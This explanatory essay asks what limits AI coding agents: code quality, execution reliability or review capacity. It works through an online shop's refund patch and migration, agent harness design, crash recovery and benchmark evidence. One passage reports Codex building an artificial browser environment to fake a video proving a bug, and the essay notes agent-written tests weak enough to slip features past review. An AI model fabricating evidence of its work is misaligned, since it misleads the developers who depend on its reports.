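# What limits AI coding agents: the quality of their code or the reliability of their actions

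## How a coding agent works and where it can fail

An AI coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop on a software project. It reads the code, calls tools that edit files or run commands, gets the results back, and continues until it stops or someone stops it. Earlier coding assistants, such as the first version of GitHub Copilot in 2021, completed lines or blocks of code while a programmer typed. An agent can take on a whole task and return a finished change. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated that 15 to 20% of projects on GitHub, the most common code-hosting site, had adopted agents to some extent, even though most of these agents had only come out in 2025.

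People disagree about what limits these agents. Some point to generation quality, meaning how correct, secure and maintainable the code is, including the design decisions behind it. Others think the harder problem is reliable execution, which means carrying out the intended actions consistently, within the authorised scope, and to the end of the task despite faults and interruptions. A third group points to review capacity, the amount of agent output that people and automated checks can judge in a given time, which may be too small even when the agents work well.

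### One request through the loop

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix the failing refund test and then apply the new migration to the staging database. The test is a small program that checks whether the shop's main program calculates refunds correctly to the cent. A migration is a script that changes a database's structure and sometimes its data. This one adds a column for the refund date and fills it in for old orders. The staging database is a practice copy, while the production database holds the real customers' orders.

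The model can only respond to this request by generating text. The harness, which is the software around the model, does everything else. It includes the prompts, tools, control loop, context management, stored state and permissions. Some papers, including *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026), also use the word scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds the first prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent is allowed to do and when it must ask for permission, the current folder, and finally the user's request. The model then generates either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. If it generates a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output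 to the prompt and queries the model again.

The repair of the refund test would go much like the example in *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's documentation of the loop behind its coding agent, Claude Code. The model generates a command to run the tests, and the harness returns the failures. The model then requests the source file and the test file. In the third round of tool calls, it makes an edit and reruns the tests, which now pass. It then writes a closing message. A cap of two rounds would have ended the run before the edit.

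The model generates the migration command as it does any other text, but the harness will run it against a database. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach, may block access to the production database. An approval prompt may also let the developer allow or refuse the command before it runs. Neither safeguard is guaranteed. Codex's sandbox, according to Bolin's account from January 2026, covers only the built-in tool for running commands, so a database connector that the developer has added must enforce its own limits. In recent versions of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, interactive sessions start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the refund patch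 with two keystrokes, but it doesn't save a copy of the database.

The prompt grows throughout a run because the harness adds every tool output to it. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a run nears that limit, the harness deletes or summarizes parts of the history, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation may be lost this way, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a project file that the harness inserts into every request. If the developer wrote "staging only" in the opening message, and the test repair then took two hundred tool calls, that instruction may be gone by the time the agent reaches the migration.

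The loop ends when the model generates a message without a tool call, such as a report that the test passes and the migration is in place. It can also end at a spending cap, at a cap on rounds, or in a crash. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that an ordinary session stops when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context, so a normal ending is weak evidence that the work is right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the shop, checking the outcome means checking that staging has the new column and that production does not.

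### Three ways for the request to go wrong

An agent may complete a run smoothly and still deliver a wrong patch. Suppose its edit rounds refunds correctly for the one order in the test but incorrectly for any order with a discount code. Every tool worked, every command stayed in scope and the tests pass, so the failure is one of generation quality.

An agent can also write a correct patch but fail while carrying out the task. For example, the harness may crash after the edit but before the migration, leaving the shop with code that expects a database column that doesn't exist yet. Or compaction may drop the instruction "staging only", so the agent runs the command in production. Reviewing the patch wouldn't reveal either failure, because both occur during execution.

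Even when everything works, the change may go unused because there isn't enough review capacity. The developer has eleven other agent changes to read, nobody opens this one, and after a month a script closes it. If the developer had accepted it unread, the shop would have got its refund fix, but accepting changes unread would also have let the discount-code bug through.

One way to tell wrong code from a bad run is to apply the patch by hand to a clean copy of the project and check whether it works. This test is less useful for the migration, where the code is also the action. A command that deletes the orders table is text the model generated by the same process as the refund patch, and the database name alone can determine whether it is safe or ruinous. Naming the wrong database looks like bad judgement, which is a defect of generation. It also looks like a failure of execution, because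 the action went beyond the authorised scope and a sandbox without production credentials would have stopped it whatever the model generated.

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent designs, treats an agent as both a controller and a text generator, and classifies its actions by how reversible they are, from read-only queries to writes, deployments and payments. This suggests a workable convention in which faults in the content of the code count as generation failures, and faults in what the agent did to files, data or systems during the run count as execution failures, regardless of what text triggered them. For example, a migration script that fills in the wrong dates is a generation failure even if the agent runs it on the right database, while running a correct script on the wrong database is an execution failure. The convention classifies failures but does not settle whether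 a better model or a tighter sandbox would be the better fix.

The three failures are hard to tell apart in public records. An agent that finishes a change on GitHub often opens a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers merge or close. For *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests from five agents and assigned a main reason for rejection to each of the 562 that were still accessible. No person had meaningfully engaged with 228 of them before they closed. Another 142 duplicated existing work, 99 failed automated builds or tests, and 19 were classed as incorrect implementations. The figure of 19 is not a reliable count of wrong patches, since a failing test often means a wrong patch too, and the quality of the 228 neglected proposals is unknown.

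In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied 353 rejected pull requests and found clear failures by the agent in 126, workflow reasons such as duplication or inactivity in 110, and no visible reason in 117. A merge rate is therefore a poor measure of code quality. It is a worse measure of execution, because a run that crashes before it opens a pull request never enters these data, and a patch can look good in them even if its run damaged a database.

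### What counts as a bottleneck

The bottleneck, in what follows, is the factor whose improvement would add the most accepted work. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Agents attempt 100 changes. The code is sound in 95% of them, 80% of the runs execute properly, and the two are independent. Reviewers can examine 60 changes, which they pick without knowing the good from the bad, and they accept exactly those that are sound on both counts. Accepted work is then

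60 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 45.6 changes.

Perfect code would raise this to 48 and perfect execution to 57. Enough reviewers to examine all 100 changes would raise it to 76, so review is the bottleneck here, even though the reviewers make no mistakes and the agents fail on 24% of their attempts.

The answer depends on the inputs. The second row below could describe an unfamiliar codebase with demanding design problems, and the third could describe long jobs that involve many outside systems.

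| Sound code | Proper runs | Changes reviewers can examine | Accepted now | With perfect code | With perfect execution | With enough reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 60 | 45.6 | 48 | 57 | 76 |
| 55% | 90% | 80 | 39.6 | 72 | 44 | 49.5 |
| 90% | 50% | 80 | 36 | 40 | 72 | 45 |

Because the three factors multiply, the bottleneck in this simple model is always the smallest of the three fractions. Two engineers who disagree about what limits coding agents may each be right about the agents they work with. (Whether the improvement is worth its price is another matter; the model ignores cost.)

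The order of the checks matters as well. If an automated check throws out the 20 failed runs in the first row before anyone reads them, reviewers spend all 60 examinations on runs that executed properly, and they accept 57. Perfect execution would not raise that number, because reviewers could still examine only 60 runs, but enough reviewers to examine every remaining run would raise it to 76. So a crash that a script can detect does relatively little harm, while a bad run that looks like a good one uses up a review or gets past it. The assumption of independence hardly affects the total. If all the unsound code came from runs that failed anyway, the original figure would be 48 instead of 45.6.

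A more serious gap is that all failures have the same weight in the arithmetic. A run that stops halfway counts as one fewer accepted change, and so does a run that overwrites the shop's production orders. Someone can believe both that review limits how much useful work agents deliver and that execution limits how far to trust them with a database, without contradiction.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

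A success rate also leaves open what happens on the next attempt. Researchers study this with reruns, in which the same model in the same harness attempts the same tasks again with nothing changed. They report two measures with confusingly similar names. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a single task with success rate p and independent attempts,

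pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

At p = 0.9 and k = 5, pass@5 is above 99.99% and pass^5 is 59%.

pass@k suits the refund patch, provided the tests are good enough to pick out the attempt that worked: the developer can discard four bad patches and keep the fifth. It makes no sense for a migration on live data, where one bad attempt may do damage that a later success cannot undo. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for work of this second sort, with simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent changes orders and flight bookings in a database.

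Measuring either one takes some care. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting a measured success rate straight into the formula for pass@k gives a consistent underestimate. The remedy is to run each task n times, count the c successes, and work out what fraction of all possible groups of k runs would qualify. Yao and colleagues give the estimates for one task as

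pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. They then average over tasks. With nine successes in ten runs, the single failure turns up in half of all groups of five, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%, and that of pass@5 is 100%. Ten runs are few, which is why 50% sits some way from the 59% that a true rate of 0.9 implies.

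An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task averages 90%, and so does an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. The first agent's pass^5 is 59%. The second's is 90%, and its pass@5 is also 90% because retries don't help it. Real agents fall in between. GPT-4o, a leading model when Yao and colleagues tested it in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt and on about 25% of them eight times out of eight. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded almost every time on some tasks, and many of its failures must have been concentrated in the others.

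## The case that code quality is the limit

If an agent fails the same task on every attempt, neither another run nor a harness that never crashes will help. People who see code quality as the limit believe that most of the failures that matter are like this. In their view, the model either doesn't work out the right change or makes one that works today but makes the next change harder, so agents most need a model that reasons better.

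Mehta (2026) argues this from an experiment in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*. Mehta attributes most first-attempt failures to weak reasoning, "which a stronger model or more effort prevents". Developers often add tools to an agent in the hope of better software, but a tool helps only with the kind of failure its developers foresaw, whereas better reasoning should reduce failures of many kinds.

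In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, take it as settled that models can write correct code and ask whether they can write good code. In Insight Tech APAC's *Opus 5 has outgrown the review pass I built for it* (2026), a developer describes making the agent critique its own work before it opened a pull request, because it often delivered half a feature or missed a security boundary. According to the title, Anthropic's Opus 5 has outgrown that step. This is one developer's experience, but it fits the quality view's prediction that some of what developers build around a model only makes up for the model's weaknesses.

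A poor design decision also stays in the codebase, where every later change has to work around it, whereas a run that crashes can often just be repeated. The calculation for the online shop left this out because it gave every change the same chance of being sound. If bad code makes the next change more likely to fail, quality matters more than that calculation suggests.

### More reasoning against more tools

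Mehta had agents build a retrospective board 90 times from one detailed specification. A retrospective board is a shared web page where team members post and sort cards about how their work went. A human evaluator checked 14 features in each version. A feature earned three points if it worked the first time, two if the agent fixed it after one prompt describing the error, and one if it never worked.

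The main comparison used Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. At the lower level, 5 of 18 runs produced an application in which everything worked the first time, compared with 16 of 18 at the higher level. The number of corrective prompts fell from 16 to 3, while the median cost rose by between 9% and 29%, depending on the other settings. Mehta also gave some agents a tool for opening the application in a browser and looking at it. Every agent that had the tool used it, but scores stayed the same, and the median cost rose by 42% at the lower level and 68% at the higher one.

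A browser tool can't help when an application won't start, and that was the problem in 55 of the 100 features that failed at the first attempt across all 90 runs. These failures happened either directly on the evaluator's machine or inside Docker, which packages a program with what it needs to run. One frequent cause was a database module that doesn't compile in a minimal Docker container. Agents that chose a different kind of database never had this problem.

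Under the convention adopted earlier, most of these count as generation failures, even though they look like execution failures, because the fault was in the code and the choice of components. The classification is less certain for some failures because the evaluator tested everything on a Windows machine, while the agents may have worked in a Unix-like environment. An application could therefore run during the agent's session and still fail the evaluation. Some of the lost points may reflect a difference between the two machines that more careful reasoning happened to allow for.

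The result also doesn't show that reasoning effort beats tools in general, because the tool tested was aimed at the wrong problem. Mehta accepts that a tool for test-building the container could have caught many of the failures. Extra effort did not always work either. When Mehta added a one-paragraph instruction to make the interface look polished, only 1 of 6 runs at the higher effort level was perfect the first time. The headline comparison leaves out the runs with that instruction. With them included, the figures are 6 of 24 at the lower level and 17 of 24 at the higher, which is still a large difference.

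Moving to a newer model also had mixed results. At the lower effort level, the share of runs whose Docker container worked the first time rose from 5 of 26 with Opus 4.6 to 18 of 24 with Opus 4.7, but the share that failed to start directly on the machine also rose, from 1 of 26 to 10 of 24. These results come from one application, one evaluator and mostly one family of models, and Mehta did not assign the conditions at random. They are good evidence that more reasoning can prevent many faults in a new, well-specified program, but we can infer little from them about changes to a large existing codebase, where the tests may not reveal the faults.

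### How a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

The online shop's refund patch can show how that happens. Suppose the shop stores prices in cents and discounts as percentages. The code below contains the function that calculates what a customer pays, the agent's new refund function, and the only test of refunds.

```python
def amount_paid(order):      # existing code, used at checkout
    return sum(round(p * (100 - order.discount) / 100)
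               for p in order.prices)

def refund(order):           # the agent's patch
    return round(sum(order.prices) * (100 - order.discount) / 100)

def test_refund():           # the only test
    order = Order(prices=[995, 995, 995], discount=0)
    assert refund(order) == 2985
```

The test passes. But when a customer buys the same three items with a 15% discount code, the checkout rounds each discounted price from 845.75 to 846 cents, so the customer pays $25.38. The refund function adds up the discounted prices before rounding the total from 2,537.25 to 2,537 cents, so the customer gets back $25.37.

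The test is weak, since a single discounted order would have exposed the error. Nobody wrote down the requirement that a refund must equal what the customer paid, because everybody at the shop knows it. The patch also duplicates the discount calculation instead of calling `amount_paid`, so if the shop later adds a loyalty discount at checkout, refunds will be wrong again even if nobody changes the refund code. The missing cent could also break another service, such as a bookkeeping program in a separate repository that stops when a refund differs from the original payment. The refund test never runs that program. The better patch is a single line, `return amount_paid(order)`.

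Security requirements also often go unstated. The developer doesn't say who may ask for a refund, and a test that checks the refund amount will pass even if a stranger can trigger the refund.

Lu and colleagues give a real example in which the only flaw is in the design. The task was to send every warning in a C++ program through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings that ran over several lines, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream, where the function also prints. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, but if a maintainer later changes where the function prints, only the first line of each of these warnings will move.

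Benchmark tests miss some faulty patches. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the faults of coding benchmarks, cites an analysis of patches that a benchmark had counted as successful. Of these, 7.8% failed tests that the projects' developers had written, and 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix. The models in that analysis are old, and behaving differently is not always an error. The paper's more lasting point is that tests of this sort check local behaviour, not whether a patch reuses existing code, follows the project's conventions or fits its architecture.

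An agent can write more tests itself, but these tend to share its blind spots. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, reports that the engineers he knows who care about testing rate the tests that models write by default somewhere between worthless and marginally useful. One of them, a compiler engineer, describes the standard as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Luu has had a worse experience than weak tests. In 2025 he asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug and to prove it with a video. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but Codex had built an artificial browser environment to produce that result. Every tool call worked, and the evidence was false. (Luu doesn't conclude that a better model is all anyone needs. He thinks a reasonable set-up around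 the model is at least as important.)

### What maintainers would merge

A more direct way to judge quality is to ask a codebase's maintainers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did this with patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from real issues in Python projects. Hidden tests decide whether a patch succeeds. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing who or what had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests.

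Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats that rate as the best achievable and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates still averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

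Some of the patches that passed were verbose or ignored the project's standards, while others were incorrect because they broke other code or did not fix the issue.

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after review, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the objections. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally rely on. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the measurement problem remains because any model can pass a test that leaves out what a maintainer cares about.

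FrontierCode, the benchmark from Lu and colleagues, grades patches by maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks from 36 projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed blockers, or faults that would stop them from merging a patch, and less serious quality criteria. Tests check some criteria, others limit which files a patch may change, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. A patch with any blocker scores zero, and other patches get a weighted share of the points. In June 2026 the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

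These numbers don't estimate how often an agent's everyday work is good enough, since the authors selected for difficulty. Cognition also sells a coding agent and has an interest in how people measure such products. Maintainers might also disagree about what counts as a blocker. One might refuse the `LOG_WARNING()` patch, and another might merge it and tidy it up later. METR's reviewers turned down almost a third of patches their own projects had already merged, which suggests that a fair amount of "quality" is a matter of taste.

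### Code that deteriorates as it grows

Differences in taste matter less if poor structure makes later work fail. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents build on their own earlier code. Each of its 36 problems starts with a small program and adds requirements in stages, with 196 stages in total. One begins with a search tool for Python files, to which the agent must later add support for other programming languages, structural patterns and automatic fixes. An agent that wrote every part of the first version specifically for Python has a lot to rewrite. At each stage the agent gets the new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

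None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. This standard is strict because each stage's tests include all the earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages when only the tests for new requirements are counted, and 66.8% when only the tests of core functions are counted. So the agents mostly built code that worked in the main cases but failed in the details.

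Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their measure of erosion starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every branch. They weight it by the function's number of lines:

mass = CC × √lines.

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20, and ten functions of 16 lines, each with a CC of 3. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 12 each, so erosion is 200 / 320, or about 63%. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 human-maintained Python projects. It rose during 77% of the agents' attempts and in 53% of the human projects. The main function of one program by Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent pasted in a near-identical pair of branches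 for each of seven options and never moved them into a shared function.

This is evidence that agents write code that is hard to extend, but it is weaker evidence that the bad structure then causes failures. The pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% between the start and the end of the problems, and the cost per stage more than doubled, but later stages may be harder. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give agents the same late requirement on both clean code and eroded code. The comparison with human projects is also imperfect, since many of them are established packages that people have maintained for a long time.

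The benchmark also casts doubt on the idea that better models will fix the problem unaided. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote slightly more eroded code than Opus 4.5. A prompt listing bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21%, which is below the human average, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across models, code written under such prompts started out cleaner but generally deteriorated at about the same rate as code written without them. A developer could get tidier code by asking for it, but not code that was both tidy and correct, and that does look like a limit in the model. The experiment did not include newer models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

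### Good engineering and rejected results

Agents can also make bad decisions at a higher level than program structure. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

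This is very clean evidence for the quality view. The agents wrote the code and ran it to the end, so a failure to execute can't explain the outcome. The research that the code served is what fell short. But there were only two cases, and the people judging them had already worked out their own answers to the same questions. Research also takes more judgement than most software work, so an agent that can't yet produce a publishable finding may still be able to fix a refund test.

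### The objection from near-perfect scores

The main objection is that agents now score close to the maximum on fixing well-described issues. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led SWE-bench Verified in June 2026 with 95.0%, and the top score on the revised SWE-Bench Pro V2, a harder successor, is 99.4%. If agents can fix nearly all of these issues, the quality of their code seems unlikely to be what limits them.

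What a benchmark score shows depends on the tasks in the benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified* starts from pull requests that maintainers merged. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports that its makers kept only those that resolved an issue, changed a test file, and turned at least one failing test into a passing one. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) notes that human annotators then removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests, which made up 68.3% of the sample they examined. The fixes are small, and the human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. A high score therefore shows that an agent can find the relevant code and make a limited change when somebody has already worked out what is wrong and how to check it. That ability is useful and covers a large part of maintenance. But because of how the tasks were selected, the benchmark doesn't test whether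 an agent can work out what an unclear request means or which design will suit later requests.

SWE-bench Verified scores are hard to trust even for the tasks the benchmark does contain. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) summarizes the audit's two complaints as contamination, meaning models have seen the problems in training, and badly designed tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

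About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, which leaves 418 without a known flaw of this kind. A model that scores 95% has passed 475 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. An agent can pass a flawed task honestly if it happens to pick the function name or error message that the test requires. But luck seems unlikely to explain 57 such passes, and a model that had seen the original fixes in training would pass more easily. This doesn't prove that a model remembered any particular answer, but it makes the last ten points or so of a top score poor evidence of skill.

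OpenAI complains that strict tests reject correct patches. Fixing those tests would not stop bad patches from passing, which is the problem METR studied. The `LOG_WARNING()` patch would still get full marks on a benchmark with perfectly fair tests of behaviour, and so would the refund patch if no test included a discount.

The same model can score very differently under the two kinds of grading. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Digital Applied, and 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks. The tasks differ as well as the grading, so quality can't explain the whole gap, but the gap is too wide to settle the question of code quality from the SWE-bench score alone.

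The objection does have force for the future. By October 2026, LLM Reference listed Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the same tier of FrontierCode in its version 1.1. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet. Because a patch with a blocker scores zero and no patch can score more than 100%, the model must have cleared every blocker in at least 54.6% of its attempts. The two versions are not strictly comparable, but a rise of 20 points in four months is fast for tasks that maintainers designed to be hard. People who think better models matter most can count it in their favor. If the rise continues, code quality will also stop being the limit on more and more kinds of work, beginning with those where a maintainer can write down in advance what a good patch looks like.

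## The case that execution is the limit

People who see execution as the limit believe that models already write adequate code for much everyday work. But even a good patch has no effect until something applies it. In their view, problems begin when a harness has to turn that code into lasting changes to files, databases and services over hours of work, so agents most need better engineering around the model.

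*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that reason and act through code, treats the model's reasoning as one bottleneck of autonomy. The other is whether the harness, the software around the model, can dependably carry the model's output into long-running actions and stored state. An article on the site of Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, goes further and says the gap between a clever model and dependable software "is not primarily a model-quality issue". The article gives its writers' views, not the company's. In its example, a business's billing, checkout and invoicing services share a field called `discount_rate`. An agent that sees only the billing service renames the field there, passes the local tests and breaks the other two services. A harness that covered all three repositories could have found the other uses and asked the developer to confirm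 a wider change.

The renamed field is a generation failure under the earlier convention, because the fault is in the code. Someone who blames code quality could argue from the same example that a better engineer would have searched for other uses of the field before renaming it. The example does show that a harness can sometimes prevent bad code with little effort. But the case for the execution view is stronger when the code is fine and the change still doesn't take effect, or takes effect twice.

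In the monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) draws on 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concludes that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. The causes include badly built tests, poor code retrieval, lost state and failed recovery. Jarmak also finds that an improvement measured in one layer of the system often fails to show up in finished tasks, so a better harness does not guarantee better results.

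### How small failures add up

Much of the appeal of the execution view comes from the arithmetic of long tasks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, a study of the source code of Anthropic's agent, cite a calculation by the engineer Chip Huyen. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing a task of 100 steps is

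0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%.

Now suppose the harness notices every failed step, undoes it and gives the agent one more try. A step then fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and the chance of completing the task becomes

0.9975^100 ≈ 78%.

The model is no better than before. But if the harness detects only four in five failures, the chance drops to about 30%, because the undetected failures stay in the work.

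The 95% figure is invented, and the same arithmetic can support the view that code quality is the limit. A model that went wrong on one step in 400, instead of one in 20, would also reach 78% without retries. Proponents of the execution view can answer that adding a retry loop takes only ordinary software, while cutting errors twentyfold takes a new model.

The assumption that the harness notices failures is harder to defend. A crashed command is easy to notice, but when a refund is one cent short, the whole difficulty may be noticing the error. Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs in which four models attempted 50 tasks. One of the models submitted work every time, but only 44% of its attempts passed an independent check. More retries wouldn't have helped the rest unless something had first detected that they were wrong. Liu and colleagues themselves cite industry surveys suggesting that deployed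 agents mostly fail through silent mistakes, not crashes. If so, better crash recovery alone wouldn't prevent most failures.

### What the harness does between model calls

Liu and colleagues traced how Claude Code 2.1.88 handles each turn of the loop. Their account shows that many things must go right even in a short run.

First, the harness has to parse the tool calls and run them in a safe order. Suppose one response from the model contains requests to read two files, edit the refund function and run the refund test. Claude Code can run read-only operations side by side, but it runs operations that make changes one at a time so that the test doesn't start while the edit is half done. It also returns the results in the order of the requests, even if a later one finishes first. When a shell command fails, the harness stops the other processes still running alongside it.

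The output of a failed command goes back to the model like any other tool result. The Thoughtworks piece recommends checks that print almost nothing when they pass and a detailed report when they fail, since every line of output takes up space in the context window. A failing refund test should return the expected amount, the actual amount and the line of code, so that the model has what it needs for the next attempt.

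The model can't respond to an error that makes the model call fail. If a response hits the cap on its length, Claude Code can raise the cap and try again, up to three times in a turn. If the prompt is too long, the harness tries to shorten the history before ending the run. If the main model is unavailable, a fallback model can take over. Without these measures, one overly long log file could end a run after two hours of good work.

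Compaction has five steps in this version of Claude Code, some of which depend on settings that may be off. The harness first replaces oversized tool outputs with references, then trims old history, makes finer cuts, and substitutes summaries for parts of the conversation. It has the model summarize the whole history only if the prompt is still too long. The earlier steps use less compute and lose less information.

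The harness works out how full the context window is from a token count attached to the model's latest message. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often about the size of a word, that a model processes.) Trimming old history doesn't change that count, so the trimming step has to report separately how much it saved. Otherwise, the harness would treat the window as still full and might summarize material it could have kept. The agent would then lose details unnecessarily, and to the developer this would look like a mistake by the model. Liu and colleagues point out that users can't easily inspect what compaction removed.

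### Picking up after a crash

A context window is lost when the program that assembles it exits, so anything a later session needs must be on disk. Claude Code writes messages, tool results and compaction markers to a transcript file as they occur, and it rarely changes earlier lines. Compaction shortens what the model receives but leaves the transcript whole. When a user resumes a session, the harness rebuilds the conversation from this file but doesn't restore permissions the user granted only for the earlier session.

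The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) defines a checkpoint as saved conversation and file state that the user can rewind to. Liu and colleagues confirm from the source code that the saved file state covers only changes to files, so rewinding wouldn't undo the shop's migration.

The hardest case is a crash between an action and the record of that action. Suppose the migration processes old orders in batches. The harness records that it is about to run batch 24, sends the command, and crashes.

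| When the harness dies | What its record contains | State of batch 24 | Right next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it writes down the plan | Nothing about batch 24 | Unchanged | Start batch 24 |
| After the plan, before the database saves the change | The plan | Unchanged | Run batch 24 |
| After the database saves the change, before the harness notes it | The plan | Changed | Go on to batch 25 |
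| After the harness notes it | The plan and its completion | Changed | Go on to batch 25 |

The two middle rows have identical records but different correct next steps. Jarmak calls this the commitment gap. Having the harness record completion before acting wouldn't remove the gap, because a crash in between would leave a batch marked complete that never ran.

A database can close the gap for its own data by saving the change and the record in one transaction, so either both take effect or neither does. But an outside payment provider can't take part in the shop's transaction, and a harness can't close the gap this way if it keeps its record in a file on a laptop.

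The usual way around the gap is to make the action idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. A replacement agent can then run batch 24 again without working out whether it already went through.

### A migration interrupted halfway

Suppose the shop's migration fills in refund dates and also converts old refund amounts from dollars to cents, working through 40,000 orders in batches of 1,000.

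```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN refund_date date;

-- repeat for each batch of 1,000 orders
UPDATE orders
SET refund_date = CAST(refunded_at AS date),
    refund_amount = refund_amount * 100      -- dollars to cents
WHERE id BETWEEN :first AND :last;
```

The harness crashes after 23 batches. In a new session, the agent runs the script again, and the first command fails because the column already exists. The harness returns this error to the model, and the agent makes the obvious repair by deleting the first command and running the rest. The script finishes without an error, but it multiplies the first 23,000 amounts by 100 a second time. A $25 refund, which the first run had correctly converted to 2,500 cents, is now 250,000 cents, or $2,500.

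A safer script leaves the old amounts alone and writes the converted ones to a new column:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN IF NOT EXISTS refund_date date;
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN IF NOT EXISTS refund_cents integer;

-- repeat for each batch of 1,000 orders
UPDATE orders
SET refund_date = CAST(refunded_at AS date),
    refund_cents = refund_amount * 100
WHERE id BETWEEN :first AND :last;
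```

As long as the original amounts don't change, the script computes the same `refund_cents` every time it runs, so the agent gets the same result whether it restarts from the beginning or from batch 24.

Some actions can't be rewritten this way. If the script pays customers through a payment provider, a second run may pay them twice. For these cases, Jarmak describes a procedure in which the harness records what it is about to do, along with an identifier for the operation, before it acts. If the harness then crashes, its replacement finds the record of the unfinished operation and retries with the same identifier. This only works if the outside service recognizes the identifier, so that a provider that has already handled "refund for order 1047" returns the first receipt instead of paying again. If the provider ignores the identifier, someone has to compare the shop's records with the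 provider's before anyone retries.

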